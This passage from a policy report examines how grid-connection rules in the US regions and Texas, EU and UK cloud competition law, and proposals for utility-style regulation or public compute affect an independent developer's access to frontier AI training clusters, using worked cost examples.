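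All six operators have now filed proposals, which Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares. The Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the central plains, would share the cost of upgrades among its customers only up to the lesser of $500,000 per MW and $25 million. For a 200 MW cluster the limit is $25 million, so if the upgrades cost $100 million, the new customer would owe the other $75 million over up to 40 years and have to provide financial security for it. This protects households, but a developer planning a 145-day run is unlikely to want an obligation that could last decades.

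PJM proposes to connect customers sooner if they agree to cut their consumption within five minutes when told to. The first failure would bring a 120-day suspension, and the second would end the service. A training run can stop and resume from a saved copy of the model, but leaving chips idle is expensive. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, 100,000 chips cost $250,000 an hour to rent. One of the Southwest Power Pool's proposed services would cut customers off completely when the price of electricity rises above $25 per megawatt-hour. At that price, the electricity for those chips costs only $5,000 an hour. A developer would much rather pay a high price for power than lose it, so the cheapest service suits it badly.

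New England's grid operator would require customers who want guaranteed service to bring new power supply, a condition much like the one FERC had just refused PJM. FERC has yet to rule on the six filings. Because they differ, a site that is easy to connect in one region may be impractical in another.

### The queue in Texas

Texas runs most of its grid separately from the rest of the country and has the fastest-growing data centre market. By August 2026 large customers had asked the state's grid operator, ERCOT, for 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres. The state's record demand is 91 GW (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). Companies that are unsure where they will build have an incentive to apply in several places, so the total is a poor guide to how much power they will use. The chairman of the state's utility commission has said that much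 of the demand will never arrive.

On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre project in the queue. ERCOT stopped approving power for new data centres of 75 MW or more and postponed "Batch Zero", its first study of large customers as a group. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, ERCOT conditionally sorted the requests in September.

| Status in the Batch Zero study | Projects | Power requested |
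|---|---|---|
| Top tier ("base load") | 204 | 66.4 GW |
| Second tier ("studied load") | 158 | 127.9 GW |
| Excluded | 373 | 302.2 GW |

ERCOT excluded about 61% of the requested power. The excluded requests were not necessarily speculative, since some may have come from serious projects that were less advanced. Even the top tier would add demand equal to nearly three-quarters of the state's record.

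Deposits are a common way to discourage speculation. Under draft Texas rules, a company that withdrew would pay the utility's costs and recover only 20% of its remaining per-megawatt deposit, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). If the remaining deposit were $50,000 per MW, a company that abandoned a 200 MW project would lose $8 million of its $10 million. That loss would hurt a speculator with no customers, but it is less than 1% of the independent developer's $870 million bill for compute. A hyperscaler could afford to hold several places in the queue at that price.

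Abbott added a pause on environmental permits on 21 September. State officials lifted it in mid-November, and SpaceX soon received an air pollution permit for a $24 billion data centre, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The pause on grid connections still appeared to be in force at the end of November. It may not cover sites that generate all their own power, which would help companies that can finance a private power station. Abbott lost re-election, and his successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium when she takes office in January.

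The audit includes questions about who owns and controls each project, and the answers could show whether a few companies hold many places in the queue. The public may not learn much from it. By 3 December only six of more than 400 projects were willing to publish their individual answers, which cover energy, water and noise, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT must finish the audit by 10 December, and the state's regulators are due to discuss it a week later.

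### The bill on who pays

Congress tried to deal with the cost of upgrades nationally. The Ratepayer Protection Act would have required utility regulators to consider, but not adopt, charging large customers for the upgrades they need. The House passed it by 417 votes to 3. On 30 September 2026 the Senate voted 57 to 43 to advance it, short of the 60 votes needed (Associated Press, *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes*, 2026). Most Democrats opposed it as too weak. Senator Martin Heinrich's competing bill would direct FERC to make large customers pay.

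The disagreement was therefore mostly about compulsion, and both parties accepted that data centres should pay the costs they cause. This is a good way to allocate costs, but it can favour early arrivals. The first data centre in an area may use spare capacity on existing lines, while the next has to pay for a new line.

### What this means for training

None of these rules mentions frontier models, and they count a bank's megawatts the same way as an AI developer's. But they treat existing and new customers differently. PJM's proposal would record existing large customers' demand as a baseline and study only increases. The owner of a 200 MW data centre full of web servers could presumably replace them with AI chips and start a frontier training run without joining the queue, as long as the site's demand did not rise, while a new customer with the same chips would have to wait.

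PJM expects to accept the first applications under its faster process in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*, and the study would take 12 months. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a run that matched the frontier in November 2026 would be 1/25 of the frontier's size when the study ended in late 2028, and the connection would still have to be built.

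In practice, the independent developer will rent from a company that already has a power supply. American electricity law protects that company from undue discrimination by the grid operator but does not extend that protection to the company's tenants. A hyperscaler can therefore rely on fair access to the grid to build a data centre and then refuse to rent it to a competing developer.

Delays in getting new connections also constrain the hyperscalers. Faster studies could help the specialist AI clouds to expand, but stopping companies from holding connections they do not use would help more directly. A standard contract that staff of the Texas utility commission proposed in November would let ERCOT reassign a customer's grid capacity in specified circumstances. If those circumstances included long disuse, another company could open a data centre there without waiting for a new power line.

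## Current competition rules for cloud providers

Of the EU, the UK and the United States, only the EU has binding competition rules written to protect cloud companies' customers. These rules mostly help customers leave a cloud provider, rather than help independent developers gain access to one.

### The right to leave under the Data Act

The EU's Data Act has applied since September 2025. It covers cloud companies of every size that serve customers in the EU, so CoreWeave has much the same duties as Amazon. A customer may move to another provider, or to its own machines, on no more than two months' notice. The old provider normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible.

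Cloud providers may currently charge customers for switching to another provider, but only at cost. From 12 January 2027, they may not charge for switching at all, so customers who switch will no longer pay egress fees (charges for moving data out of a cloud). Providers may still charge these fees to customers who use two clouds side by side, but the fees must not exceed the provider's costs.

The interoperability duties depend on the service. A seller of basic infrastructure must take reasonable steps to help a departing customer get equivalent results from the same type of service elsewhere. Sellers of platforms and finished software must provide open interfaces and let customers export their data in a common format. No provider has to develop new technology or hand over trade secrets.

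A cluster built to one developer's design probably falls outside some of these rules. The act's ban on switching charges and its duty of equivalence do not apply to services that are mostly custom-built for one customer and that the provider does not sell from its catalogue. The act also defines a cloud service as a shared pool of resources that customers can call up on demand, which poorly describes 100,000 chips reserved for one company. It does not count early termination penalties as switching charges, so a customer with the right to leave can still owe most of the contract price.

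### The gatekeeper cases against Amazon and Microsoft

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, imposes duties on "gatekeepers", large companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. The European Commission can enforce the DMA without proving that a company is dominant, the step at which the developer's competition claim would probably fail. The act covers cloud computing, but the Commission had not designated any cloud service by the end of 2025.

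The main obstacle was how the act counts users. It presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. *Gatekeepers in the Cloud* (Manganelli, 2026) points out that people count as a cloud's end users only if they deal with the cloud company directly and pay for the service. If a bank runs its app on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, the bank's millions of customers don't count. A cloud company would also be less likely to reach the business-user threshold if it drove competing software makers off its platform, because it would then have fewer business users.

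The Commission can also designate a company below the thresholds if it has a significant impact on the EU market, is an important gateway and holds an entrenched position. On 18 November 2025 it opened investigations of Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure on that basis. It left out Google Cloud because early evidence suggested it played a less important role, according to Agence Europe's *Cloud sector could soon be subject to strictest DMA obligations*.

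On 25 June 2026 the European Commission told Amazon and Microsoft that, in its preliminary view, their clouds qualify. Its *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites their large and locked-in user bases, high switching costs, and investment that seems to have outpaced that of competitors. It adds that AI tools and partnerships have become decisive when customers choose a cloud, and that AWS and Azure seem to keep much of the new demand from AI within their own ecosystems. This finding is mainly about companies that buy AI services, so it offers little evidence about who can rent a frontier cluster.

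Amazon replied that competition in Europe is healthy and objected to overlapping regulation, since the Data Act already deals with interoperability. Several of the DMA's data duties do cover similar ground, which supports Amazon's objection. Microsoft complained that regulators were ignoring Google's growing power. Google had 14% of the global cloud market in early 2026, not far behind Microsoft's 21%, while Amazon had 28%. Google's absence matters to independent developers because Google makes its own frontier models and has a stake in Anthropic.

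Manganelli raises a more serious legal difficulty. A cloud that rents out infrastructure supplies an input, much as a power company does, rather than connecting businesses with their customers. He argues that lock-in can make an existing gateway more durable but cannot turn a supplier into one. He suggests that the Commission could instead rely on the clouds' marketplaces, where software companies sell to the clouds' customers, or on their wider ecosystems, since an office that adopts Microsoft 365 tends to end up on Azure. If the Commission relies mainly on size and lock-in, Amazon and Microsoft could argue in court that they are suppliers, not gateways.

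The act sets a 12-month target for such investigations, which passed on 18 November 2026 without a decision. On 30 November Reuters, citing two people with direct knowledge, reported that the Commission would designate both clouds within weeks and add new conditions, which the sources would not describe (CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper rules*). TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* reported that the decision was still pending in early December. Once designated, the companies would have six months to comply, so the duties would not bind them before June 2027. That is about 19 months after the investigations opened, long enough for four consecutive 145-day runs by the developer, though much shorter than the Android Auto case, which took more than six years.

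### What a designated cloud would have to do

The DMA's duties were mostly written with app stores, search engines and phones in mind. These are the ones that could bind a cloud:

| Duty under the DMA | What it could do for the independent developer |
|---|---|
| Not to compete with business customers using their non-public data | Protects information about the size and timing of its run |
| To give customers free, continuous access to their data and let them move it | Little beyond the Data Act |
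| Not to set disproportionate general conditions for ending a service | May soften standard contracts, but perhaps not negotiated ones |
| Not to make customers use the gatekeeper's identification service | Could make it easier to leave |
| Not to make one designated service a condition of using another | Prevents some forms of bundling |
| To let providers of related services interoperate with features the gatekeeper uses itself | Might secure equal technical features, though the wording is unclear |

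The ban on using customers' data would forbid a designated company from timing its own launch based on what it learns from renting chips to a competitor. But a breach would be hard to detect because the information only has to pass between two divisions of the same company.

Manganelli thinks the rule on identification services could matter more than it seems to. Its drafters were thinking of buttons such as "Sign in with Google", but he argues that it could also cover the systems each hyperscaler uses to control which employees and programs may use which resources. A customer that leaves a hyperscaler has to rebuild all those permissions. Covering these systems would be valuable for a company with thousands of applications, but a developer with one very large training job has much less to rebuild.

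The interoperability duty could be more useful to the developer. One part covers only operating systems and virtual assistants, but another covers hardware and software features that the gatekeeper uses when it provides services alongside its platform. A developer that had already rented a cluster might claim a right to the same links between chips that the cloud company's own AI division has. The Commission would have to decide whether training a model counts as a service provided alongside the platform, and whether a right to interoperate includes a right to better equipment.

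The Digital Markets Act's limits on self-preferencing apply to ranking, such as the order of search results, so a cloud company could still reserve its next free cluster for its own AI division.

Manganelli finds a broader duty in a clause that forbids gatekeepers from restricting users who want to switch between applications accessed through the platform. He argues that this duty, which he calls "cloud neutrality", could require a cloud company to supply independent software makers on terms no worse than those it gives its own businesses, if the Commission spelled it out in detail. That would be close to what the developer needs, but the clause is a weak basis for it because it protects users who switch applications and contains nothing about the price of infrastructure or who gets it. A court might read the clause generously in light of the act's aims, but a developer would be unwise to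 plan a training run on that assumption.

The DMA requires fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access, with published conditions and a way to settle disputes, but only for app stores, search engines and social networks. The Commission can extend this duty to clouds through secondary legislation if a market investigation finds a need. One ground for doing so, that a practice denies others "the same access to a key input as the gatekeeper", closely fits the developer's complaint.

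The third investigation opened in November 2025 could provide the evidence. It covers obstacles to interoperability, limits on customers' access to data, bundling and imbalanced contract terms (EUbusiness, *EU launches probe into Amazon and Microsoft cloud computing services*, 2025). The Commission also scheduled a discussion of the financial terms on which customers buy cloud services, and its report is due by May 2027 (EU Reporter, 2026). None of these topics specifically concerns who gets AI chips in a shortage.

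If the access duty for app stores were extended to cloud providers, the Commission would also need a rule for allocating scarce capacity. An app store can admit another app without removing one, but a full cluster cannot take another customer.

The DMA also protects only business users established in the EU, so a French developer would probably be covered even if its chips were in Texas, while an American developer with no European establishment would not. The Commission can exempt a gatekeeper from a duty on grounds of public security, and in urgent cases it can do so provisionally. This could matter if a cloud company wanted to refuse a dangerous customer. The Commission can order structural remedies only after systematic violations, which normally means at least three decisions against the gatekeeper in eight years.

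### Voluntary commitments in Britain

The UK chose a lighter approach. In July 2025 the CMA's cloud inquiry group recommended that the authority investigate AWS and Microsoft for "strategic market status", the British equivalent of gatekeeper designation. The CMA can set conduct rules for each company with this status and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking them. On 31 March 2026 the CMA instead accepted voluntary commitments on egress fees and interoperability.

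The main argument for accepting commitments is speed. The CMA can impose conduct rules only after it designates a company as having strategic market status, and the investigation can take nine months. Amazon and Microsoft had also disputed the need for intervention, citing heavy investment and rapid change in the market. However, a company that breaks a voluntary commitment does not face the fines it would face for breaking a conduct rule, and customers cannot be sure how long the commitment will last.

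The commitments also left Microsoft's software licensing unresolved. Designation would let the CMA consider intervening on that too, according to a CMA statement that the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes.

The British regime is more flexible than the DMA because the CMA writes rules for each company rather than starting from a fixed list. The CMA could in principle tell a designated cloud company how to allocate AI chips between its own division and outside developers. But its cloud investigation concentrated on ordinary services, and the commitments it accepted do not help outside developers get a cluster.

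### The United States

The United States has no law on access to cloud compute, switching or egress fees, so an American developer has to rely on general antitrust law. In late 2024 the FTC reportedly opened a broad inquiry into Microsoft, including its cloud business, software licensing and AI products, but it appears not to have brought a case.

Even a successful case might not help the independent developer much. Microsoft charges more for its software on competitors' clouds, which matters to a company with hundreds of Windows servers, but training clusters generally run Linux, a free operating system. A remedy covering how Microsoft allocates AI chips would be more useful, but the FTC would need evidence that Microsoft had used its market power to disadvantage a competing developer.

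In early 2024 all three hyperscalers stopped charging egress fees to customers who leave their clouds altogether. They did so worldwide, so American customers benefited without a US law requiring the change. The EU's Data Act had entered into force that January, although its limits on those fees did not apply until September 2025. A global company may find it simpler to change its terms everywhere than to keep separate ones for Europe, at least when the change costs it little.

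### The rules applied to a training run

Suppose the independent developer has a cluster in one cloud and wants to move to another, taking 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) of data with it. At an assumed egress fee of $0.05 per gigabyte, the move costs:

10,000,000 gigabytes × $0.05 = $500,000

Moving ten petabytes would cost $500,000, which is about 0.06% of the $870 million run, or two hours' rent for 100,000 chips. Ten petabytes is also a generous allowance. A partly trained model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 32 terabytes, at 16 bytes per parameter including the working data needed to resume training. Moving it would cost $1,600.

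An ordinary cloud customer may have much more at stake. A video archive that spends $1 million a year on cloud services and stores 2 petabytes would pay $100,000 to leave, a tenth of its annual bill. (The archive is invented, but many companies store a great deal of data and do little computing with it.)

Other obstacles cost the developer far more. Suppose it must pay in full for the six months left on a one-year reservation, and the new cloud uses a different type of chip, on which the developer's software achieves 36% of peak speed instead of 40%.

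| Obstacle to moving | Cost to the developer (arithmetic) | Rule that deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| Egress fee on 10 petabytes | $500,000 | Data Act, from January 2027 |
| Six months left on the reservation | Up to $1.1 billion | None directly; perhaps the DMA's rule on termination terms |
| Slower training on the new chips | Nearly $100 million a run | None |
| No other cluster available | The run cannot continue | None |

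The remaining rent is about 2,200 times the egress fee, so no plausible change in the assumptions would make the fee the bigger problem.

It is less clear that the law should make long contracts easier to leave. Specialist AI clouds borrow against these contracts, and if customers could leave on two months' notice and owe nothing, lenders would charge more interest or refuse to lend. Hyperscalers could still fund much of their construction from existing revenue, so a rule meant to help customers might leave them with fewer sellers. Letting customers sublet unused months would probably do less harm, because the seller would still be paid and another developer could use the chips.

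Chip-specific software is even harder to address through regulation. A developer that has written its software for Google's chips may find no equivalent service elsewhere. The Data Act requires providers to help customers get equivalent results, but it does not require Google to offer its chips through a competitor or to rewrite the developer's software. Common programming tools that work well on several types of chip would help more, and developers and chip makers already have commercial reasons to build them.

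Switching rules do help the developer in some indirect ways. Cheaper data transfers make it easier to store data with a hyperscaler and rent chips from a specialist AI cloud, which could bring the specialists more customers and encourage them to expand. The developer must also sell its finished model, often to companies whose data is already in AWS or Azure. Those companies have a reason to prefer the hyperscalers' own models, which they can use without moving their data, and lower transfer costs weaken that advantage. The Data Act may therefore help the developer more after it has trained its model than while it is looking for a cluster.

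## Proposals to regulate compute as a utility or supply it publicly

European law gives customers the right to leave a cloud provider but does not require providers to accept them. Some American scholars and campaigners would go much further and regulate cloud companies as utilities, as governments once regulated railways and telephone networks. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan, including the text of a bill. *Engineering the Cloud Commons* (2025), by the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, reaches similar conclusions. Other governments have bypassed the debate over regulation and started to supply compute themselves.

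### The case for treating the cloud as a utility

Proponents of utility regulation argue that society cannot do without cloud computing, that three companies control most of it, that their control harms innovation and makes failures worse, and that utility law already has suitable remedies. Each claim is stronger for cloud computing in general than for frontier training.

Narechania and Sitaraman's *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who suggested in 1961 that computing might one day be a public utility like the telephone. Ramzanali's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) describes outages at Amazon and Microsoft in October 2025, caused by human error, that locked some people out of their bank accounts and took down the websites of Alaska Airlines and Costco. These are good reasons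 to care about ordinary cloud services, but when a training cluster fails, one developer restarts from a saved copy of its model. Training compute is essential to independent developers, while the public depends on it only through the models it is used to produce.

The evidence on concentration has a similar gap. Ramzanali compares the three hyperscalers' share of cloud revenue, about two-thirds, with the market shares of the top three American broadband companies (68%) and airlines (63%). But American airlines have set their own fares since 1978, so concentration does not always lead to price regulation. The three hyperscalers' share of the world's AI data centres, about 60%, is more relevant, although it counts sites rather than chips.

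High switching costs partly explain concentration. Narechania and Sitaraman cite businesses that would not change cloud provider even for a 20% discount. That discount would save the independent developer $174 million, so it probably would switch.

The claim that concentration harms innovation rests partly on FTC documents about scarce chips. Ramzanali cites them as showing that one hyperscaler gave a startup lower priority to serve a large AI partner. This is close to what the independent developer fears, but the hyperscaler might have put the partner first anyway because it was also a very large customer. The Open Markets Institute believes that concentration has almost certainly held back rival clouds. CoreWeave's growth counts against this, though Ramzanali notes that in May 2025 its market value was still about one-fortieth of a hyperscaler's.

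Utility law has remedies, and the case for each depends on the details. The main American advocates are also less independent of one another than a reader might assume from the number of publications. Ramzanali works at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Sitaraman also belongs to it, and Ramzanali thanks Sitaraman for his comments.

### Taking AI models away from the cloud companies

Ramzanali's bill would give cloud companies 12 months to stop owning, controlling or having a "beneficial interest" in any business that develops, sells or uses AI models or applications, or that sells finished software over the internet. Google would have to give up either Google Cloud or Gemini, and Amazon either AWS or nearly all its other businesses. A cloud company could still use AI to run its own data centres.

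Control starts at 25% of a company's shares, profits, assets or board seats. A beneficial interest can be smaller, because it covers any stake that gives its holder commercially sensitive information or influence over strategy. This definition would probably include the hyperscalers' stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, since the FTC found that developers shared revenue figures and infrastructure plans with their cloud partners.

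Separation would remove most of the motive for refusing the independent developer. In the earlier example, the cloud company gave up $278 million on compute to gain $400 million in its AI business. Without an AI business, it would only lose the $278 million. It could still legally hold a passive 24% stake in a competing developer, with no board seat and no inside information. Its share of the $400 million gain would then be $96 million, less than the $278 million it would lose by leaving chips idle. In a shortage, however, refusing would cost the company nothing, so the $96 million would still be a reason to refuse.

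However, separation might also reduce the number of sellers. The bill exempts private clouds, so Meta and SpaceX could keep training models in their own data centres. If SpaceX rented spare chips to the independent developer, it would probably become a cloud provider under the bill and have to give up Grok, so it would presumably keep the chips to itself. The bill also has no minimum size, so a small cloud that fine-tunes models for its customers would have to choose between the two businesses.

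The bill could also cause problems for AI developers that own stakes in cloud providers, because it treats anyone with a beneficial interest in a provider as a provider. For example, OpenAI has invested in CoreWeave. If that investment gave OpenAI access to CoreWeave's confidential plans, OpenAI could not lawfully make AI models until it gave up the access or the shares.

The draft also does not specify who gets the chips when a company splits. Google could move its best clusters into a private data centre company for Gemini before the deadline and leave the rest with Google Cloud. The new Google Cloud would have no reason to turn the developer away but might not have a large enough cluster.

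Separation also would not make outages less harmful, because an independent AWS would be just as large and its outages would take down just as many websites. The Open Markets Institute therefore also wants regular audits, stress tests and government purchasing that favours smaller clouds. These measures deal with resilience more directly.

Ramzanali argues that a break-up would not punish shareholders, because the parent company would sell its shares in the cloud business and so exchange one asset for another. Some investors think the parts would be worth more separately, but if that were clearly true, the companies could have split already. A separate AWS could probably pay for its own expansion, since it earns about two-thirds of Amazon's profits. Google Cloud is smaller and might find it harder to keep building at the same rate without its parent.

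### Equal treatment and the duty to serve

Narechania and Sitaraman prefer separation to neutrality rules because it is easier to enforce. A regulator can see whether a company owns an AI business, but it has to monitor prices and service to know whether that business gets special treatment. They still think separated companies need neutrality rules, since an independent cloud provider could favour some customers or charge others prohibitive prices.

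Ramzanali's bill would ban cloud companies from discriminating between "similarly situated" customers in access, price and quality of service. The ban would cover a cloud company's own businesses and any company in which it has invested. The cloud company could not use private information about its customers' computing to guide other business decisions, and it would have to publish its prices, its grounds for refusing service and its rules on who gets priority.

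Equal prices would do little for outsiders if a cloud company still had an AI division. Suppose it charged everyone $5 per chip-hour. The independent developer's run would cost $1.74 billion, while the AI division's payments would stay within the group, so only the developer would be worse off. A neutrality rule on price therefore also needs either separation or a price cap.

A duty to serve also goes further than equal treatment. A cloud company that refused every customer with less than three years of accounts would treat new companies alike, but the independent developer would still get no compute. The Open Markets Institute wants cloud companies to serve all comers on fair terms, with a dedicated regulator to enforce the duty. Its *Taming the Hyperscalers* calls for a similar duty in Europe under a central EU body.

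A company under this duty would have to accept a developer that could pay and met the published conditions, and put its own AI division in the same queue. The developer could still wait a long time, because the duty would not free chips that other customers are using. The company could also refuse some customers, because Ramzanali would limit equal access to lawful and reasonable uses and require identity checks on foreign customers.

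### Discounts, shares and reservations

The bill bans volume discounts and discounts for committed spending, which Ramzanali considers a way to keep customers from leaving. The effect on the independent developer would be mixed. Suppose a cloud company charges its AI partner $2.00 per chip-hour, the developer $2.50 and small customers $3.50, and a ban leads it to charge everyone $2.70. The developer would pay $0.20 more per chip-hour, but it would pay the same price as the partner.

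| Customer (hypothetical prices) | Before | After | Change on a 347-million-hour run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI partner | $2.00 | $2.70 | +$243 million |
| Independent developer | $2.50 | $2.70 | +$69 million |

The developer pays $69 million more, but its partner-backed competitor loses an advantage worth $174 million. Small customers pay less.

Many discounts, however, reflect real savings. A customer who reserves chips for a year spares the seller the risk that they will sit idle. A lower hourly rate for a one-year reservation is arguably a discount for committed spending, so the bill might ban the contracts that specialist AI clouds borrow against. Meyers and Bourreau think discounts often show that a market is competitive, and recommend monitoring whether they lock customers in. A published scale of discounts, open to anyone who commits to the same amount for the same time, would preserve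 the savings and make favouritism easier to spot, though it would still mainly help the largest buyers.

Payment in shares is harder to police. If the independent developer had only $600 million in cash, it might offer the cloud company $270 million of its own shares for the rest of the run. If the developer were worth $1.5 billion, the cloud company would own 18% of it, below the 25% limit. But an investor of that size would normally want to see the developer's accounts, and that access would probably create a beneficial interest and break the separation rule.

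A neutrality rule alone would allow the deal, but the regulator would have to value the shares. If they were really worth $200 million, the developer received a hidden discount of $70 million, or 8% of its bill. Valuations of young AI companies easily differ by more than that. Meyers and Bourreau would allow such partnerships unless there was evidence of harm, and would look hardest at exclusivity clauses. For a developer short of cash, this seems better than a complete ban, which would take away one of its few ways to pay.

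Reserved capacity matters more than either, because it determines whether there is a cluster to rent. The bill forbids a cloud company from prioritising an affiliate when supply is scarce. But an affiliate that signs a five-year reservation is arguably in a different position from a developer that needs 145 days, so the company can claim a neutral reason for putting the affiliate first. A first-come, first-served rule could also favour the affiliate, which can learn about a new site before anyone else.

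One alternative is to reserve part of each large site for outside customers. If none came forward, leaving 100,000 chips idle at $2.50 per chip per hour would cost $6 million a day. Offering the capacity before construction would be cheaper. American gas pipeline companies often hold an "open season", in which any customer can request space on a planned pipeline. A cloud company could do the same with planned clusters and publish who asked for what. Independent developers would have to plan a year or two ahead, but they would at least hear about a cluster at the same time as the company's own AI division.

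### Guessing how long a chip will last

Narechania and Sitaraman include regulated prices among their possible tools, but Ramzanali's bill does not. A cloud company subject to a price cap would have to sell chip-hours to outsiders at a price based on its costs, even if its own AI division could earn more from them. Independent developers would pay less, provided they could get the chips. To calculate the company's costs, the regulator would first have to decide how long a chip lasts.

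Take a chip that costs $30,000 and assume that someone rents it every hour of the year:

| Working life | Hours rented | Price needed to recover the chip's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 43,800 | $0.68 per hour |
| 4 years | 35,040 | $0.86 per hour |
| 3 years | 26,280 | $1.14 per hour |

The $1.14 matches the earlier figure for a $40,000 chip whose cost was spread over four years. The range excludes electricity, buildings and a return for investors. If customers rent the chip only 80% of the time, it rises to between $0.86 and $1.43.

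The difference between the three-year and five-year prices is about $160 million on one run for the independent developer, and it can determine whether the cluster is worth building for its owner. If the regulator assumes five years but the chip is worth renting for only three, the owner recovers only $18,000 of each chip's $30,000 cost and loses $1.2 billion on 100,000 chips. If the regulator assumes three years but the chip lasts five, customers pay $50,000 per chip and overpay by $2 billion across the cluster.

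An error can go either way, because a newer chip may end an older one's useful life early, while a shortage may prolong it.

Regulators of power companies can address this problem when a power station closes early by letting its owner recover the rest of its cost from future customers, who have no other supplier. If a cloud company tried to recover the cost of obsolete chips by raising prices on new ones, its customers could rent from a competitor that had no old chips to pay for. Full recovery therefore depends on the company's hold on its customers, which advocates of regulation want to weaken.

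Price regulation is therefore the least promising part of the case for regulating AI chips as a utility. It might work for electricity, buildings and cooling, which change more slowly than chips, but those make up a smaller share of the cost of compute.

### Whether to act before there is proof of harm

Meyers and Bourreau's July 2025 paper, *What policy interventions for a competitive AI sector?*, contains the most developed case against acting early. They point out that the competition problems authorities have identified mostly concern what might happen as the market develops, not conduct that has already taken place. They also do not expect AI to become a "winner takes all" market. They want any new duty to be narrow and to let a company show that its conduct has benefits.

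They also defend vertical integration, where one company operates at several stages of production, because it can help an expensive and risky idea reach the scale it needs. They argue that a cloud company that favours its own model is therefore not necessarily harming customers, and that a ban in advance would stop beneficial cases as well as harmful ones. Amazon, one of their sponsors, also commissioned *The European telecoms regulatory framework* (Abecassis, Ryder and colleagues, 2024), which makes the more sweeping claim that cloud and telecoms differ too much for European telecoms rules to suit the cloud.

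Supporters of early action reply that waiting is also risky. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that delay gives the leading companies time to build economic and political power, which makes weak regulation or none more likely. In Issues in Science and Technology, Ramzanali argues that a cloud company able to pick winners among AI applications could stop some uses before they take off. If that happened, there might be little evidence of it, because nobody can measure the success of a model that was never trained.

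That argument is reasonable, but it would justify almost any intervention, so the size of the remedy matters. Publishing allocation rules and offering new clusters openly would do little harm if the fear of favouritism were wrong, and would produce the evidence that both sides lack. Breaking up three of the world's largest companies within a year would do great harm if the fear were wrong, and would be hard to undo. The existing evidence supports published rules and open offers much better than it supports a breakup.

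### Compute from the government

Governments can also sell compute themselves, which does not require them to prove that any company has misbehaved. Narechania and Sitaraman call this a public option, meaning a public service that competes with private ones. They want the government to run the computers itself, because buying researchers time on Amazon's cloud adds to Amazon's revenue. The Open Markets Institute proposes a more limited role for public compute, reserving it for sensitive data and for researchers, non-profits and startups that the market serves badly.

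Governments announced the figures below between January 2024 and January 2026, so some will have changed.

| Programme | Capacity | Price | Who may use it | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | Time on existing research computers, plus donated commercial services | Free | Mainly US researchers and teachers | Pilot began in January 2024 |
| CalCompute, California | None yet | Not set | Not settled | A September 2025 law ordered a plan by January 2027, if the state funds it |
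| EU AI gigafactories | Up to five, with about 100,000 chips each | Not set | Companies and researchers | EU governments approved the legal basis in January 2026 |
| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 chips in its largest machine, Isambard-AI | Free for approved projects | UK researchers and smaller companies | Isambard-AI opened in July 2025 |
| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 chips at private providers | About 65 rupees (roughly $0.70) per hour | Indian startups, researchers and public bodies | Available to rent |

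The programmes differ in how public they are. Britain paid for its own machine. India subsidises time on chips that private companies own, which is quicker to arrange and could attract new sellers. The American plan proposed at least one large supercomputer for machine learning but, as Narechania and Sitaraman point out, did not settle whether the government would run it. Its pilot has relied partly on contributions from companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia.

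Most of these machines are far too small for the independent developer's training run. At the assumed speed, Isambard-AI's roughly 5,400 chips provide 2.2×10^18 useful FLOP per second, so the 5×10^26 FLOP run would take about seven years. India's 38,000 chips would need about a year if they were all as fast as an H100 and linked together, but they are of several types and belong to different companies.

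A gigafactory with 100,000 chips could finish the run in 145 days, but the developer would need the whole site. A public operator would have to explain to hundreds of smaller users why one company got it for five months. Officials would have to choose whom to serve, as a cloud company with a full data centre does, but they would be spending voters' money. They would probably prefer many small projects to one large one.

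Public compute is much more useful for work below the frontier. A university group that wants to fine-tune a model or test its safety may need a few hundred chips for a week, and a free allocation could decide whether the project happens. Free public compute does little to restrain hyperscalers' prices, because customers with deadlines can't rely on a service with a long waiting list. In a shortage, government purchases also leave fewer chips for other buyers, at least until chip makers can expand production.

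Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest a cooperative cloud owned by its users. They have universities and non-profits in mind, but independent developers could try one too. Ten of them could buy 100,000 H100s for $400 million each at the launch price of $40,000 per chip, not counting buildings and power. Each training run takes 145 days, so if the members took turns using the whole cluster, the last would wait more than three and a half years to start. By then its planned model would be out of date. A cooperative works much better when each member needs a small share of the cluster all the time.

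### Favouring domestic supply and domestic buyers

The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to increase supply more broadly. The European Commission announced its plans for the Act in April 2025, with the aim of at least tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. More sites with electricity would help specialist AI clouds, which often lack them. The Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Submits Recommendations on Cloud and AI Development Act* objects that the main obstacle is the power of American companies, not red tape or a lack of investment, and that expansion without reform could entrench them. This objection has merit if permits go to whoever can build first. The Act could avoid this by reserving some sites for companies that do not already have large data centres in Europe, though that might leave land and electricity unused for longer.

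The proposed US GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence) would have made chip companies offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and certain other countries. The Senate included it in its annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final version that December. The January 2026 US policy on chip exports to China gives American customers a similar priority.

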